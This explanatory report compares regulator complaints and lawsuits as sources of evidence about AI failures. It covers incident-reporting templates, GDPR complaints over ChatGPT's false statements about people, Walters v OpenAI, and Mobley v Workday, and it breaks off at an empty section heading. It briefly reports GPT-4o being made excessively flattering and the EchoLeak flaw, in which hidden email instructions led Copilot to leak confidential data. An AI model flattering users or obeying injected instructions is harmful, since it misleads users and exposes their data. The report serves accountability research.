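# Complaints to Regulators and Lawsuits as Sources of Evidence About AI Failures

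## What are the two routes, and what must incident data contain to improve safety?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, the company that built the system or the organisation that used it holds most of the evidence about what went wrong. An outsider has two main legal routes to that evidence. They can complain to a regulator, which may investigate, or sue and use the court's powers to obtain records and testimony. According to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, regulators start from a weak position because they have few technical staff, can see little of proprietary systems, and face companies that invoke trade secrecy.

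*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines AI incidents broadly. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Incident data are comparable records of events that caused or nearly caused harm. Their main use is safety learning, which means finding the causes of past failures and preventing a repeat, rather than assigning blame or paying compensation.

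### One rejected applicant

In an invented case, a logistics firm buys a screening tool, a program trained on past hiring records that scores job applications and rejects those below a cut-off. A qualified woman applies. The tool lowers her score for an eighteen-month gap in her work history, when she was being treated for cancer, and she receives a rejection within the hour. She suspects that no human read her application.

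If she lives in the European Union, she can complain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to her national data protection authority. She pays nothing and needs no lawyer. The authority then runs the inquiry. It can inspect the firm's premises and order the firm to hand over information, but she has little say in what it asks for. It may reject her complaint, order the firm to change its practice, or fine it. Any fine goes to the state, so she would have to go to court for compensation. The authority tells her the outcome, but it may not publish its decision, and the public seldom sees the underlying documents.

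In the United States she would file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. A charge is a formal allegation that an employer discriminated, in this case because of disability. Filing is free, the agency can subpoena records, and federal law forbids it to make the charge public. Many charges end with a notice that the applicant may now sue.

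Most federal discrimination claims require a person to file a charge before suing, so in this field the complaint is a step toward the lawsuit. Her lawyer starts the suit by filing a document that sets out her allegations. The lawyer may work for a share of any award, so someone must first judge the case worth the expense. If the suit survives the firm's first motions to dismiss it, her side can demand the firm's emails, the tool's validation studies and other applicants' scores, and can question engineers under oath, none of which a complainant can do. The firm can also demand material from her, such as medical records. Judges often issue protective orders, which limit who may see the material the parties exchange. Many suits that get this far settle on confidential terms, and few reach a verdict.

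"Complaint" can mean a report of harm or unlawful conduct to a regulator or, among US lawyers, the document that opens a lawsuit. Calling the lawyers' document a "court pleading" avoids the confusion. "Discovery" can mean finding out that a system has failed, or the US procedure by which each side in a lawsuit compels documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. "Pre-trial discovery" is a clearer name for the procedure. Finding out about failures often depends on people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

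The applicant's suit rests on discrimination law. If the software had been steering a car that hit her, she would probably have sued under tort law, which lets people claim money for harm caused by another's wrongful conduct. Product liability is the branch of tort that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. US courts recognise three kinds of defect: manufacturing flaws, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. The choice of claim affects what evidence a plaintiff can get, because pre-trial discovery covers only material relevant to the claims and defences in the suit. A design claim puts engineering alternatives in dispute and so gives access to design documents, while a discrimination claim may give access to the pass rates of different groups of applicants.

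### Allegations, compelled evidence and findings

Evidence from either route comes in three grades. The lowest is an allegation, a statement that nobody has yet tested, such as the applicant's EEOC charge or her court pleading. The next is a document or testimony that a regulator or court forced someone to provide. The highest is a finding, a conclusion that a court or regulator reached after weighing evidence.

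When a US judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit at the outset, the judge has assumed that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and asked only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Those facts remain allegations, and a settlement does not usually change that.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, is designed to include incidents supported only by allegation, the lowest grade of evidence. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by the database's editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The editors draw on press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, and had catalogued more than 750 incidents when they wrote the paper.

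Higher-grade evidence is more reliable but not always more useful to an engineer. A finding answers a legal question, typically whether a firm more likely than not broke a rule, and it can be correct without identifying which component failed. An internal test report showing that the tool marked down every gap longer than a year would help an engineer more than a verdict for the applicant. Compelled evidence can also mislead, because opposing lawyers choose it to win a case. An email that looks damning in a court filing may come from someone who misunderstood the system.

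### What a useful record holds

To stop the tool from repeating its mistake, an engineer needs eight things: the event, the system version, its inputs and outputs, the conditions of use, the cause, the severity, the denominator and the repair. The denominator is the number of uses or people exposed, which is needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Forty wrongful refusals are 10% of 400 applicants with career gaps but 0.1% of 40,000.

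The OECD framework covers most of this information, but in little depth. Perset and colleagues gathered 88 criteria from four existing schemes, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of them, and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory, and they describe the harm better than the AI system involved.

| Item | In the screening case | In the OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
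| Event | An automatic refusal of a qualified applicant, with its date | Title and description mandatory; date optional |
| System version | The vendor's release and the firm's settings that day | Optional |
| Inputs and outputs | The application as the tool read it, the score, the cut-off | No dedicated field; supporting material mandatory, steps to reproduce optional |
| Conditions of use | Whether a recruiter checked refusals | Optional fields for business function, task and autonomy |
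| Cause | The tool treated a career gap as a sign of poor performance | Relation of system to incident mandatory; links to model or training data optional |
| Severity | What the refusal cost her, and how many others it hit | Severity and harm type mandatory; quantified harm optional |
| Denominator | How many applicants the tool scored, and how many had gaps | No count; optional field for breadth of deployment, from pilot to widespread |
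| Repair | A changed model, a second look at past refusals | Optional |

So many fields are optional because the OECD wants anyone to be able to file a report, and the rejected applicant does not know which version of the tool scored her. As a result, a form with every required field filled in may still be useless for finding a cause.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, show how much more an investigator needs. They write about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, but much of their scheme also applies to the screening tool. They sort causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as bad input, and cognitive errors, meaning visible lapses in how the system handles a task. Each kind of cause calls for a different repair. The vendor must retrain the tool if it learned from biased hiring records,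 but retraining would not help if the tool misread a date in her file.

Ezell and colleagues' example of a system factor is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the problem. An outsider without a log of those changes could hardly have formed that hypothesis. Outsiders also lacked the records needed to explain EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not establish from them why the assistant complied. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the history of Microsoft's defences.

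Because such material is sensitive, Ezell and colleagues recommend that a report include the exact version and redacted logs, while the developer keeps the full logs for investigators who ask. This works only if the logs still exist when investigators ask for them. At the time of their paper, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If a hiring vendor did the same, and an applicant filed her EEOC charge on the last day of the basic 180-day limit, the logs would have been gone for five months.

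Templates also differ in whom they count. Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's fields with those of the European Commission and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The Commission's template focuses on harmed users. In the screening case, the user is the employer, not the woman who lost the job. Sidhu and colleagues' own template counts users and non-users separately and requires reporters to mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

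That last feature matters because some facts cannot be recovered. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, and some of their children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not determine when the algorithm was first used in the decisions, when the harm ended, or whether to record one incident or one for each family. They warn that gaps will remain even under mandatory incident reporting, which legally requires companies to report specified events whether or not anyone complains or sues. Devices may fail to log the relevant data, and it may be impossible to prove that the harm would not have happened without the AI system. In its 2025 list of components for incident reports, CSET recommends an independent investigative agency to uncover facts that are not apparent when the report arrives.

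### Accountability and learning

Holding a firm accountable requires proof that it broke a specific duty. Improving safety doesn't require identifying who was at fault, but it does require enough detail about the incident to change the system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and observes that few systems serve both goals. Combining them is difficult because a firm will not volunteer a report that it expects to be fined for. US aviation addresses this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system. The aviation regulator mostly cannot use the reports for enforcement.

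The two goals also differ over near misses. If a recruiter had noticed the low score and interviewed the applicant anyway, the applicant would have little to sue over, but the tool would have the same fault. Near misses can make up most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Lawsuits for damages exclude nearly all such events. GDPR complaints exclude fewer, because a complainant has to allege unlawful handling of her data but need not show a loss.

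Accountability is compatible with learning from failures. Both require the AI system's version number and logs, and a court can compel a firm to disclose them when it would never have volunteered them.

### Seven tests for a source of incident data

Public health officials have long experience judging imperfect reports. The CDC, the US public health agency, rates disease surveillance systems on attributes that include sensitivity, representativeness and timeliness. Adapting this approach to AI failures and legal evidence gives seven tests.

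1. Coverage is the share of harmful events that the source records at all. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her adds nothing to it.
2. Representativeness is the degree to which recorded cases resemble the unrecorded ones. The threat to it is selection, the process by which only some harms become complaints or suits.
3. Causal depth is how far the evidence reaches past the harm to the mechanism that produced it.
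4. Comparability is whether records from different cases use the same terms and fields. Two crashes of the same car model, one from needless braking and one from a misread stop sign, look alike if the reports omit technical detail.
5. Speed is the time from the event to usable evidence. The EU's AI Act, for comparison, gives companies between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.
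6. Availability to others is whether anyone beyond the parties can study the evidence. Protective orders and confidential settlements count against a source here.
7. Effect on what companies record is the hardest to observe. The prospect of handing over files may lead a firm to keep better ones, or to write less down.

Improving a source on one test can make it worse on another. An early report arrives before anyone knows the cause, so under the European Commission's template the first report gives only a likely cause and a final report gives the definitive one. The right balance depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to suspend the screening tool this week can act on a record that arrives quickly but has little detail, while the engineer redesigning the tool may do better with one case that took three years and obtained the training data.

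## What does a GDPR complaint bring out about an AI system?

A GDPR complaint starts from one person's data. Under Article 77, people who believe an organisation has processed their personal data unlawfully can complain to the data protection authority where they live or work, or where the violation happened. A non-profit organisation can also complain on their behalf. The GDPR does not define "complaint", but according to *The right to lodge a data protection complaint* (González Fuster, Ausloos and colleagues, 2022), the European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities coordinate, treats a report about other people's data as a tip rather than a complaint. A recruiter who notices that a screening tool marks down career gaps can therefore tip off the authority, but only a rejected applicant can complain. The EU's AI Act has a separate complaint right without this limit.

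At this stage the file holds only what the complainant already has, such as a rejection email, a screenshot and the firm's replies. These records may show that the event happened and when. They will rarely identify the system version or the cause, and they cannot show how many other people had the same experience.

### From complaint to decision

Article 57 requires the authority to handle the complaint and investigate it "to the extent appropriate". González Fuster and colleagues read the case law of the EU Court of Justice as requiring due diligence, but the authority still largely decides how deeply to investigate. In the screening case, an official could find a violation because the firm never told applicants about the automatic refusals, and stop without asking why the tool gave the applicant a low score.

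An official who wanted to know more could use the authority's powers under Article 58 to inspect, audit and demand information. These powers could reach training data, logs and the model itself. They go further than US pre-trial discovery in one respect, because an authority can use them before anyone has complained or sued.

Data protection authorities need staff with technical skills to investigate AI systems. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 representatives of these authorities, covering all 27 member states, between June 2022 and June 2023. FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* reports that authorities short of money and people often put complaints ahead of their other work, and that many struggle to regulate new technologies properly. FRA also wants authorities to have more investigative tools, such as undercover investigations. The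 EDPB (2023) found that most authorities consider their resources insufficient, and stressed the need for very specialised technical knowledge.

Authorities have an obvious interest in saying they lack resources, and noyb, a Vienna-based non-profit that brings many of the largest GDPR cases, disputes that excuse. It points out in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines. This is a fair objection to the claim that money alone would produce more penalties, but it does not settle whether the authorities have enough people who can examine a machine-learning model.

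Many complaints about AI products cross borders. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead, which for many big technology companies is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The complainant's own authority passes the file on and cooperates, but the lead authority runs the investigation and collects most of the evidence. González Fuster and colleagues found that authorities told complainants very little about this arrangement. If a complaint is rejected, the authority that first received it is supposed to issue the decision, so that the complainant can challenge it in a local court. In some of the decisions the researchers reviewed, a different authority appeared to have issued the rejection, for reasons they could not establish.

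A complaint can also end in an amicable settlement. The GDPR mentions this option only in its preamble and only for certain cases, but González Fuster and colleagues found that it had become important in practice. The company might delete the data or answer the request it had ignored, which may satisfy the complainant. The authority then closes the file, and nobody has to record why the system failed.

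noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) describes a harsher version. According to noyb, the Austrian authority drops cases in large numbers when a company complies at the last minute, sometimes after years of dispute, and often warns complainants that it will close the case unless they object within two weeks. This is an opponent's account. One of the practices it describes did reach the EU Court of Justice, however: the authority had limited people to two complaints a month, and the Court ruled that it may not refuse complaints on their number alone unless they are abusive.

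New EU rules will make early closure of complaints more formal. Regulation 2025/2518, which the EU adopted on November 26, 2025, is meant to make the handling of cross-border GDPR complaints more efficient and predictable (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). It introduces deadlines and common criteria for admitting a complaint. *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, says the regulation covers only cross-border cases that begin after April 2, 2027. Authorities will be able to close a complaint early if the alleged violation has already stopped, though the complainant can object (Mondaq, *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement*). Faster handling should help investigators reach logs before companies delete them, but early closure could leave less evidence, because a company that fixes a fault quickly may never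 have to explain it.

Under Article 78, complainants can take the authority to court to challenge a binding decision, or if it fails to handle the complaint or does not update them on it within three months. The authority is the defendant, so the case is mainly about how it dealt with the complaint. Article 78 gives the complainant nothing like pre-trial discovery against the company.

### What the case statistics count

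González Fuster and her co-authors, members of the Data Protection Law Scholars Network, studied what happens after someone complains. Access Now, a digital rights group, commissioned the work. The researchers analysed the law and reviewed authorities' websites in eleven countries: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. They also examined the EDPB's public register of final decisions in cross-border cases.

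They found that it was generally easy to learn how to complain online, but much harder to learn what would follow. Authorities registered and reported complaints inconsistently, so even the number of complaints was uncertain. It was also unclear how they classified case outcomes, which included various "light" or "fast" procedures as well as formal decisions. The method is limited because a website shows what an authority tells the public, not what its investigators do. But anyone comparing AI failures across countries also has to work with what the authorities publish.

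The EDPB's figures have similar gaps. Some authorities may not collect all the statistics that the European Commission requested, and the EDPB's tables show a dash where a number is missing.

Using EDPB data, noyb calculated that an average of 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, counting both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84%, and the Netherlands the lowest, 0.03%. Authorities count differently, which may explain some of this 200-fold gap.

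A fine rate is a poor measure of how much evidence complaints produce. An authority can fine a company for ignoring a request without opening a single technical file. It can also obtain a screening tool's test results, order the vendor to retrain the tool and close the case without a fine. Noyb's rate would rise with the first case and fall with the second. The rate does not track the severity of punishment either. Ireland fined in only 0.26% of cases, but its fines totaled about €476 million a year on average, the highest in the EU. The statistics also cover everything from cookie banners to unanswered emails, without a separate rate for AI systems. The share of AI complaints in which an authority obtained logs, test results or the model would be more useful, but noyb's analysis does not include it.

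Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'* reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, up 45% on 2024, and concluded 11,734. The commission also concluded 208 valid cross-border complaints, up 43%, and completed four large inquiries, with fines of more than €530 million.

Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reported that people were using AI to compile their submissions and that the commissioners asked for something short and to the point. When complaining becomes easier, the count rises even if companies behave exactly as before, so it would be a mistake to read the 45% increase in complaints as a rise in harm. Easier complaining may also bring in people who would previously have given up, which would improve coverage, but the totals cannot separate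 the two effects.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission also gathers information on AI without waiting for complaints. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its direct dealings with organisations about AI from 2021 to 2025, broken down by year and type of technology. On December 4, the commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been engaging with several global technology companies about AI agents and related model training. Such contacts can reach a company's engineers while a product is still changing, but they start from the product and may miss a harm that only the person affected has noticed.

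### Asking the company directly

People can also collect evidence themselves. Article 15 gives everyone the right to ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, and for any available information about where the data came from. The organisation must also provide meaningful information about the logic behind certain significant, fully automated decisions. A request is normally free, and the organisation generally has a month to answer. If the rejected applicant writes to the firm the day after her refusal, the logs will probably still exist when her request arrives.

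In case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what "the logic involved" means. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The contract would have cost €10 a month, and the customer's credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). She complained to the Austrian authority, and the dispute went through the Austrian courts, which eventually asked the EU Court what the company had to tell her in practice.

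The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can see which of her data it used and how. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* notes that, under the judgment, it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the company must explain any difference between the result it disclosed and the one it actually produced. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

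An answer of this kind might be that the rejected applicant would have passed without the eighteen-month gap. That is more evidence about cause than many complaint files contain. It shows which input changed the result, but not how the tool came to penalise gaps, and it covers only one person. Fifty rejected applicants who compared their answers could find a pattern, but they would still not know how many people the tool had scored.

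The ruling also has limits for chatbots. A false statement in a chat is probably not an automated decision in the GDPR's sense, so the person it is about may have to rely on the more general rights to obtain data and have errors corrected.

### When ChatGPT invents facts about a person

OpenAI's ChatGPT has produced false statements about real people in Europe and the United States. Two of the Europeans complained under the GDPR, and an American sued, which allows a rough comparison of the evidence from complaints and lawsuits.

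The earlier complaint, which noyb filed with the Austrian authority on April 29, 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth that ChatGPT had gotten wrong. The complaint did not name him, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed that he was the complainant, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). OpenAI told him that it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date. According to noyb, OpenAI also failed to disclose which data had led to the error or where they came from.

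The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that within a month the Austrian authority tried to conciliate and warned that it would send the case to Ireland if this failed. In June OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to his access request, which noyb considered incomplete. In July the authority ruled that noyb could not inspect a letter from OpenAI, but it had already sent noyb the full document, and in August it confirmed that the letter was not confidential. By January 2025 the case was with a complaint-handling unit in Dublin, and in December 2025 noyb still listed it as pending.

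The other complaint involved a far more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was, it described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with Norway's authority on March 20, 2025, argues that this breached the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. (Norway applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU.) noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (adjust it with further training), and suggested a fine.

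Much of the complaint is about which country should handle it. noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model, noting that it could find only 22 employees there on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer support. The argument did not keep the case in Norway, and by June 30, 2025 the Irish authority was leading it. noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026.

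Mark Walters, a US radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia in June 2023. A month earlier his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT falsely described it as a suit against Walters for embezzling from the foundation.

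The judge refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024. On May 19, 2025, after pre-trial discovery, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three independent grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages.

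Walters lost, but the suit left a detailed record of the incident. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) cites chat logs row by row, sworn testimony from Walters, Riehl and the foundation's head, screenshots of the warnings on Riehl's screen, and an expert report. It is a defendant's brief, and OpenAI's lawyers chose what to emphasise, but it cites an exhibit for each fact. Outsiders have a better chance of checking those exhibits since the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) granted a New York University law clinic's unopposed request to unseal the sealed parts.

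The logs contain a strong clue about the cause. Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no internet connection. In one session he pasted in text from the lawsuit, and ChatGPT summarised it correctly. He then opened a new session and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents online. When Riehl entered the link again with no other text, ChatGPT invented a summary about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. When he asked once more, the answer named Walters. An engineer could test for this failure by giving the model a link it cannot open, repeating the request, and checking whether it keeps declining or starts to invent content.

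OpenAI's statement of facts does not explain why the model generated an accusation of embezzlement or why it named Walters. Its expert, Christopher White, explained only in general terms that language models predict which words come next and can therefore generate text that contradicts their source. He considered it "nearly impossible" to foresee and prevent every such error. Walters did not rebut this evidence, which baffled the law professor Eric Goldman (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The judge noted that Walters also gave no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. His own expert might have pressed OpenAI on how it tested for invented summaries, so the evidence a lawsuit produces depends a good deal on how thoroughly the plaintiff investigates.

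The Holmen complaint raises the more troubling question of how true personal details got into a false story, but it provides no way to find out. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, and the age gap between the murdered boys was close to the real one. These details may have come from personal data in the training set, or some may have been correct by chance. OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply. An authority could use Article 58 to demand a search of the training data, but noyb's log shows no sign that one has.

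None of the three cases shows how often such errors happen. In Georgia, Riehl and Walters each re-entered the original prompts the next day and could not reproduce the false answer. OpenAI emphasized this, but two attempts are very few for a system whose answers vary. If the error appeared once in every hundred tries, two attempts would miss it 98% of the time. It would take about 300 runs without the error to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%. OpenAI's statement of facts gives no error rate for summaries, links or statements about people. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) cites only general admissions, such as OpenAI's acceptance that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2023 that it would take a year and a half or two years to get the problem to a much better place.

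The complaints, unlike the lawsuit, revealed a limit on OpenAI's ability to correct errors. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports OpenAI's explanation that it could not correct Schrems's date of birth and could only block certain prompts. This matters to anyone designing a fix, because OpenAI could suppress an answer but could not edit the fact inside the model. The limit came to light because Schrems had asked OpenAI for a correction, before any authority had investigated.

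ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen. noyb attributes the change to a newer version that searches the web, which OpenAI released to everyone and not in response to him. noyb has not dropped the case and wants the model itself corrected. If someone filed the same complaint after April 2027, OpenAI could argue that the violation had stopped, and the authority might close the case without learning whether the model still contained the false association.

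In the Georgia case, Walters never requested a retraction, and OpenAI first heard of the error when he sued. The judge credited OpenAI's general efforts to reduce false output, such as training with human feedback, and its warnings to users. Neither is a fix for what happened to Riehl, who had seen the warnings and still received the false answer.

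## What does an EEOC charge bring out about a hiring algorithm, and what does a lawsuit add?

Unlike Mark Walters, who could read the false accusation that ChatGPT had produced, a person rejected by a hiring algorithm usually gets only a form email and may never learn that software had a part in the decision. In the United States, people who suspect that such software discriminated against them can file a charge with the EEOC, as Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, did in 2021. In 2023 he sued Workday, whose software thousands of organisations use. His case lets us compare what an EEOC charge and a lawsuit revealed about the same company's products.

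### From charge to right-to-sue notice

The deadline for filing a charge is 180 days, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The EEOC normally notifies the employer within ten days, and the employer must then keep the records relevant to the charge until the matter is over. This might save the rejected applicant's score and the tool's settings from routine deletion. But the duty falls on the employer she names. If she does not know that a vendor supplied the tool, the vendor may not learn of the charge and may delete its logs on schedule.

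Before investigating a charge, the EEOC may offer mediation, a voluntary and confidential negotiation. According to its *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report*, the agency conducted 11,346 mediations in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025. It resolved 7,929 of them (70%), securing almost $245.3 million for the people who had filed charges. Mediation can work well for someone who wants money or a job, but it may reveal little or nothing about why a tool rejected people, because the parties can settle before exchanging any documents.

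If mediation fails or either side declines it, an investigator asks the employer for a written answer to the charge and can follow up with requests for information about far more than one applicant. In the screening case, the investigator might ask for the vendor's name, the cut-off, and the score and work history of everyone who applied. If the employer refuses, the EEOC may issue a subpoena, but it has to ask a federal court to enforce it. EEOC lawyers did so 13 times in fiscal 2025, according to the EEOC's *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*. There may be so few cases because employers nearly always comply, or because investigators seldom pursue a request as far as court.

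The agency then decides whether it has reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred. If not, it dismisses the charge and sends a right-to-sue notice, which gives the applicant 90 days to sue. If it finds cause, it must first try conciliation, a confidential negotiation over a remedy. About a third of conciliations succeeded in fiscal 2025. When one fails, the agency can sue the employer itself or issue the notice so that the applicant can sue. A cause finding is the agency's opinion, and a court decides the claim anew. People can also leave the process early under the federal age discrimination law, which lets them sue 60 days after filing a charge, without waiting for a notice. A charge may therefore allow a lawsuit without producing any evidence about the tool.

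All of this assumes that somebody noticed a problem and filed a charge. But any EEOC commissioner can also start one without a victim coming forward. In fiscal 2025 Columbia University agreed to pay $21 million to settle several antisemitism charges, one of which Andrea Lucas, now the agency's chair, had filed as a commissioner. In age cases the agency can investigate without a charge. These powers suit hiring software because individual applicants have no way to see a pattern, while a commissioner could act on a vendor's advertising or an academic's test of the product. Their use depends, however, on the priorities of the commissioners in office at the time.

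### What the agency counts

The EEOC received 88,201 new charges in fiscal 2025 and resolved 90,743. Before litigation, it recovered $528 million, the most in its 60-year history, for 13,351 people in private companies and state and local government. Lawsuits recovered about $27 million for 2,505 people. The agency filed 94 suits on the merits, about one for every 940 new charges. Of those suits, 64 involved firing and only 16 involved hiring, probably partly because a fired worker knows the employer, the colleagues who stayed and often the stated grounds, while a rejected applicant may know none of this.

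These figures can't be used to count algorithmic failures. The General Counsel's report sorts suits by basis, such as age or race, and by issue, such as hiring or discharge. A suit over software that rejected older applicants would be listed under age and hiring, as would a suit over a manager who did the same. The agency's public statistics on charges use the same two headings. A separate code for software would help a little, but the person filing would have to know that software was involved. An investigator could add the code after hearing from the employer, but a charge settled in mediation never reaches that stage.

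In May 2023, the EEOC trained its field staff to identify and investigate AI-related discrimination. It estimates that at least 90% of its investigators and trial attorneys attended.

The EEOC can collect a lot of evidence when it pursues a hiring practice in earnest. It alleged that Enterprise Leasing Company of Florida, a car rental firm, had failed to hire people aged 40 or older as management trainees since at least 2019. By the agency's figures, that age group submitted about 15% of applications but made up less than 3% of hires. The agency also identified more than 125 witnesses who could testify, for example, that interviewers had asked for their graduation year or that company officials had told them most candidates were fresh out of college. A consent decree ended the suit in September 2025 with $1.8 million for the older applicants, so the claims remain allegations.

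That account doesn't involve an algorithm, but a screening program could produce the same drop from 15% to 3%. The agency would then have the percentages but no witnesses to remarks made in an interview, so it would need another way to show the cause, such as running the same application through the program with different graduation years.

How much the percentages matter depends on the legal theory. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment requires proof that the employer meant to treat people differently. Disparate impact covers a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent, unless the employer can justify the practice. A vendor is unlikely to write a rule that rejects everyone over 40, but much more likely to produce a similar effect by training a model on past hires, so disparate impact is the natural theory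 for algorithmic bias.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, reasoning that the threat of liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC had earlier supported Mobley and has since deleted its guidance on AI. In her introduction to the agency's performance report, Lucas does not mention disparate impact by name, but she objects to efforts that promote "equity" in outcomes over equality of opportunity.

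The objection has some merit, since an employer that fears liability may start hiring by quota. But the policy seriously hinders the detection of faulty software, because a difference in outcomes is often the first sign that a model has learned something it should not have, and sometimes the only sign visible from outside. If the agency drops a charge because it rests on such a difference, the applicant can still sue, but her lawyers then have to pay for the statistics that a federal investigator could have demanded.

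### What Mobley knew before pre-trial discovery

Mobley filed his charge in June 2021, and the EEOC dismissed it in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Charges are confidential, so other applicants and engineers did not learn whatever Workday told the agency in those 17 months. Mobley sued on February 21, 2023.

Mobley's evidence came mostly from his own email. Mealey's reports that in the first version of the suit, he counted 80 to 100 applications since 2018. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version in January 2024, finding that Mobley had not alleged enough about Workday's role or about a specific practice that caused a disparity.

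He filed a more detailed version in February 2024, alleging that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's platform, and that all of them had turned him down. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) describes one of these applications, for a customer service job, which he said he had submitted at 12:55 a.m. The rejection came less than an hour later. He also cited Workday's website, where the company advertised that it could cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

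A rejection sent in the middle of the night is good evidence that no human read the application. It is weaker evidence of a biased model, because the employer may have set a simple rule, such as requiring a licence, that rejects applicants just as fast.

In April 2024, 17 months after dismissing Derek Mobley's charge against Workday, the EEOC filed a brief arguing that the company could be liable under federal law. The brief supported Mobley's legal argument, but in a brief of this kind the agency assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and does not test them.

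In July 2024 the judge let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, but she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she thought the number and timing of the rejections, together with Mobley's allegations about biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. Plausibility was enough at this stage, and the ruling gave him access to pre-trial discovery.

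### What pre-trial discovery added

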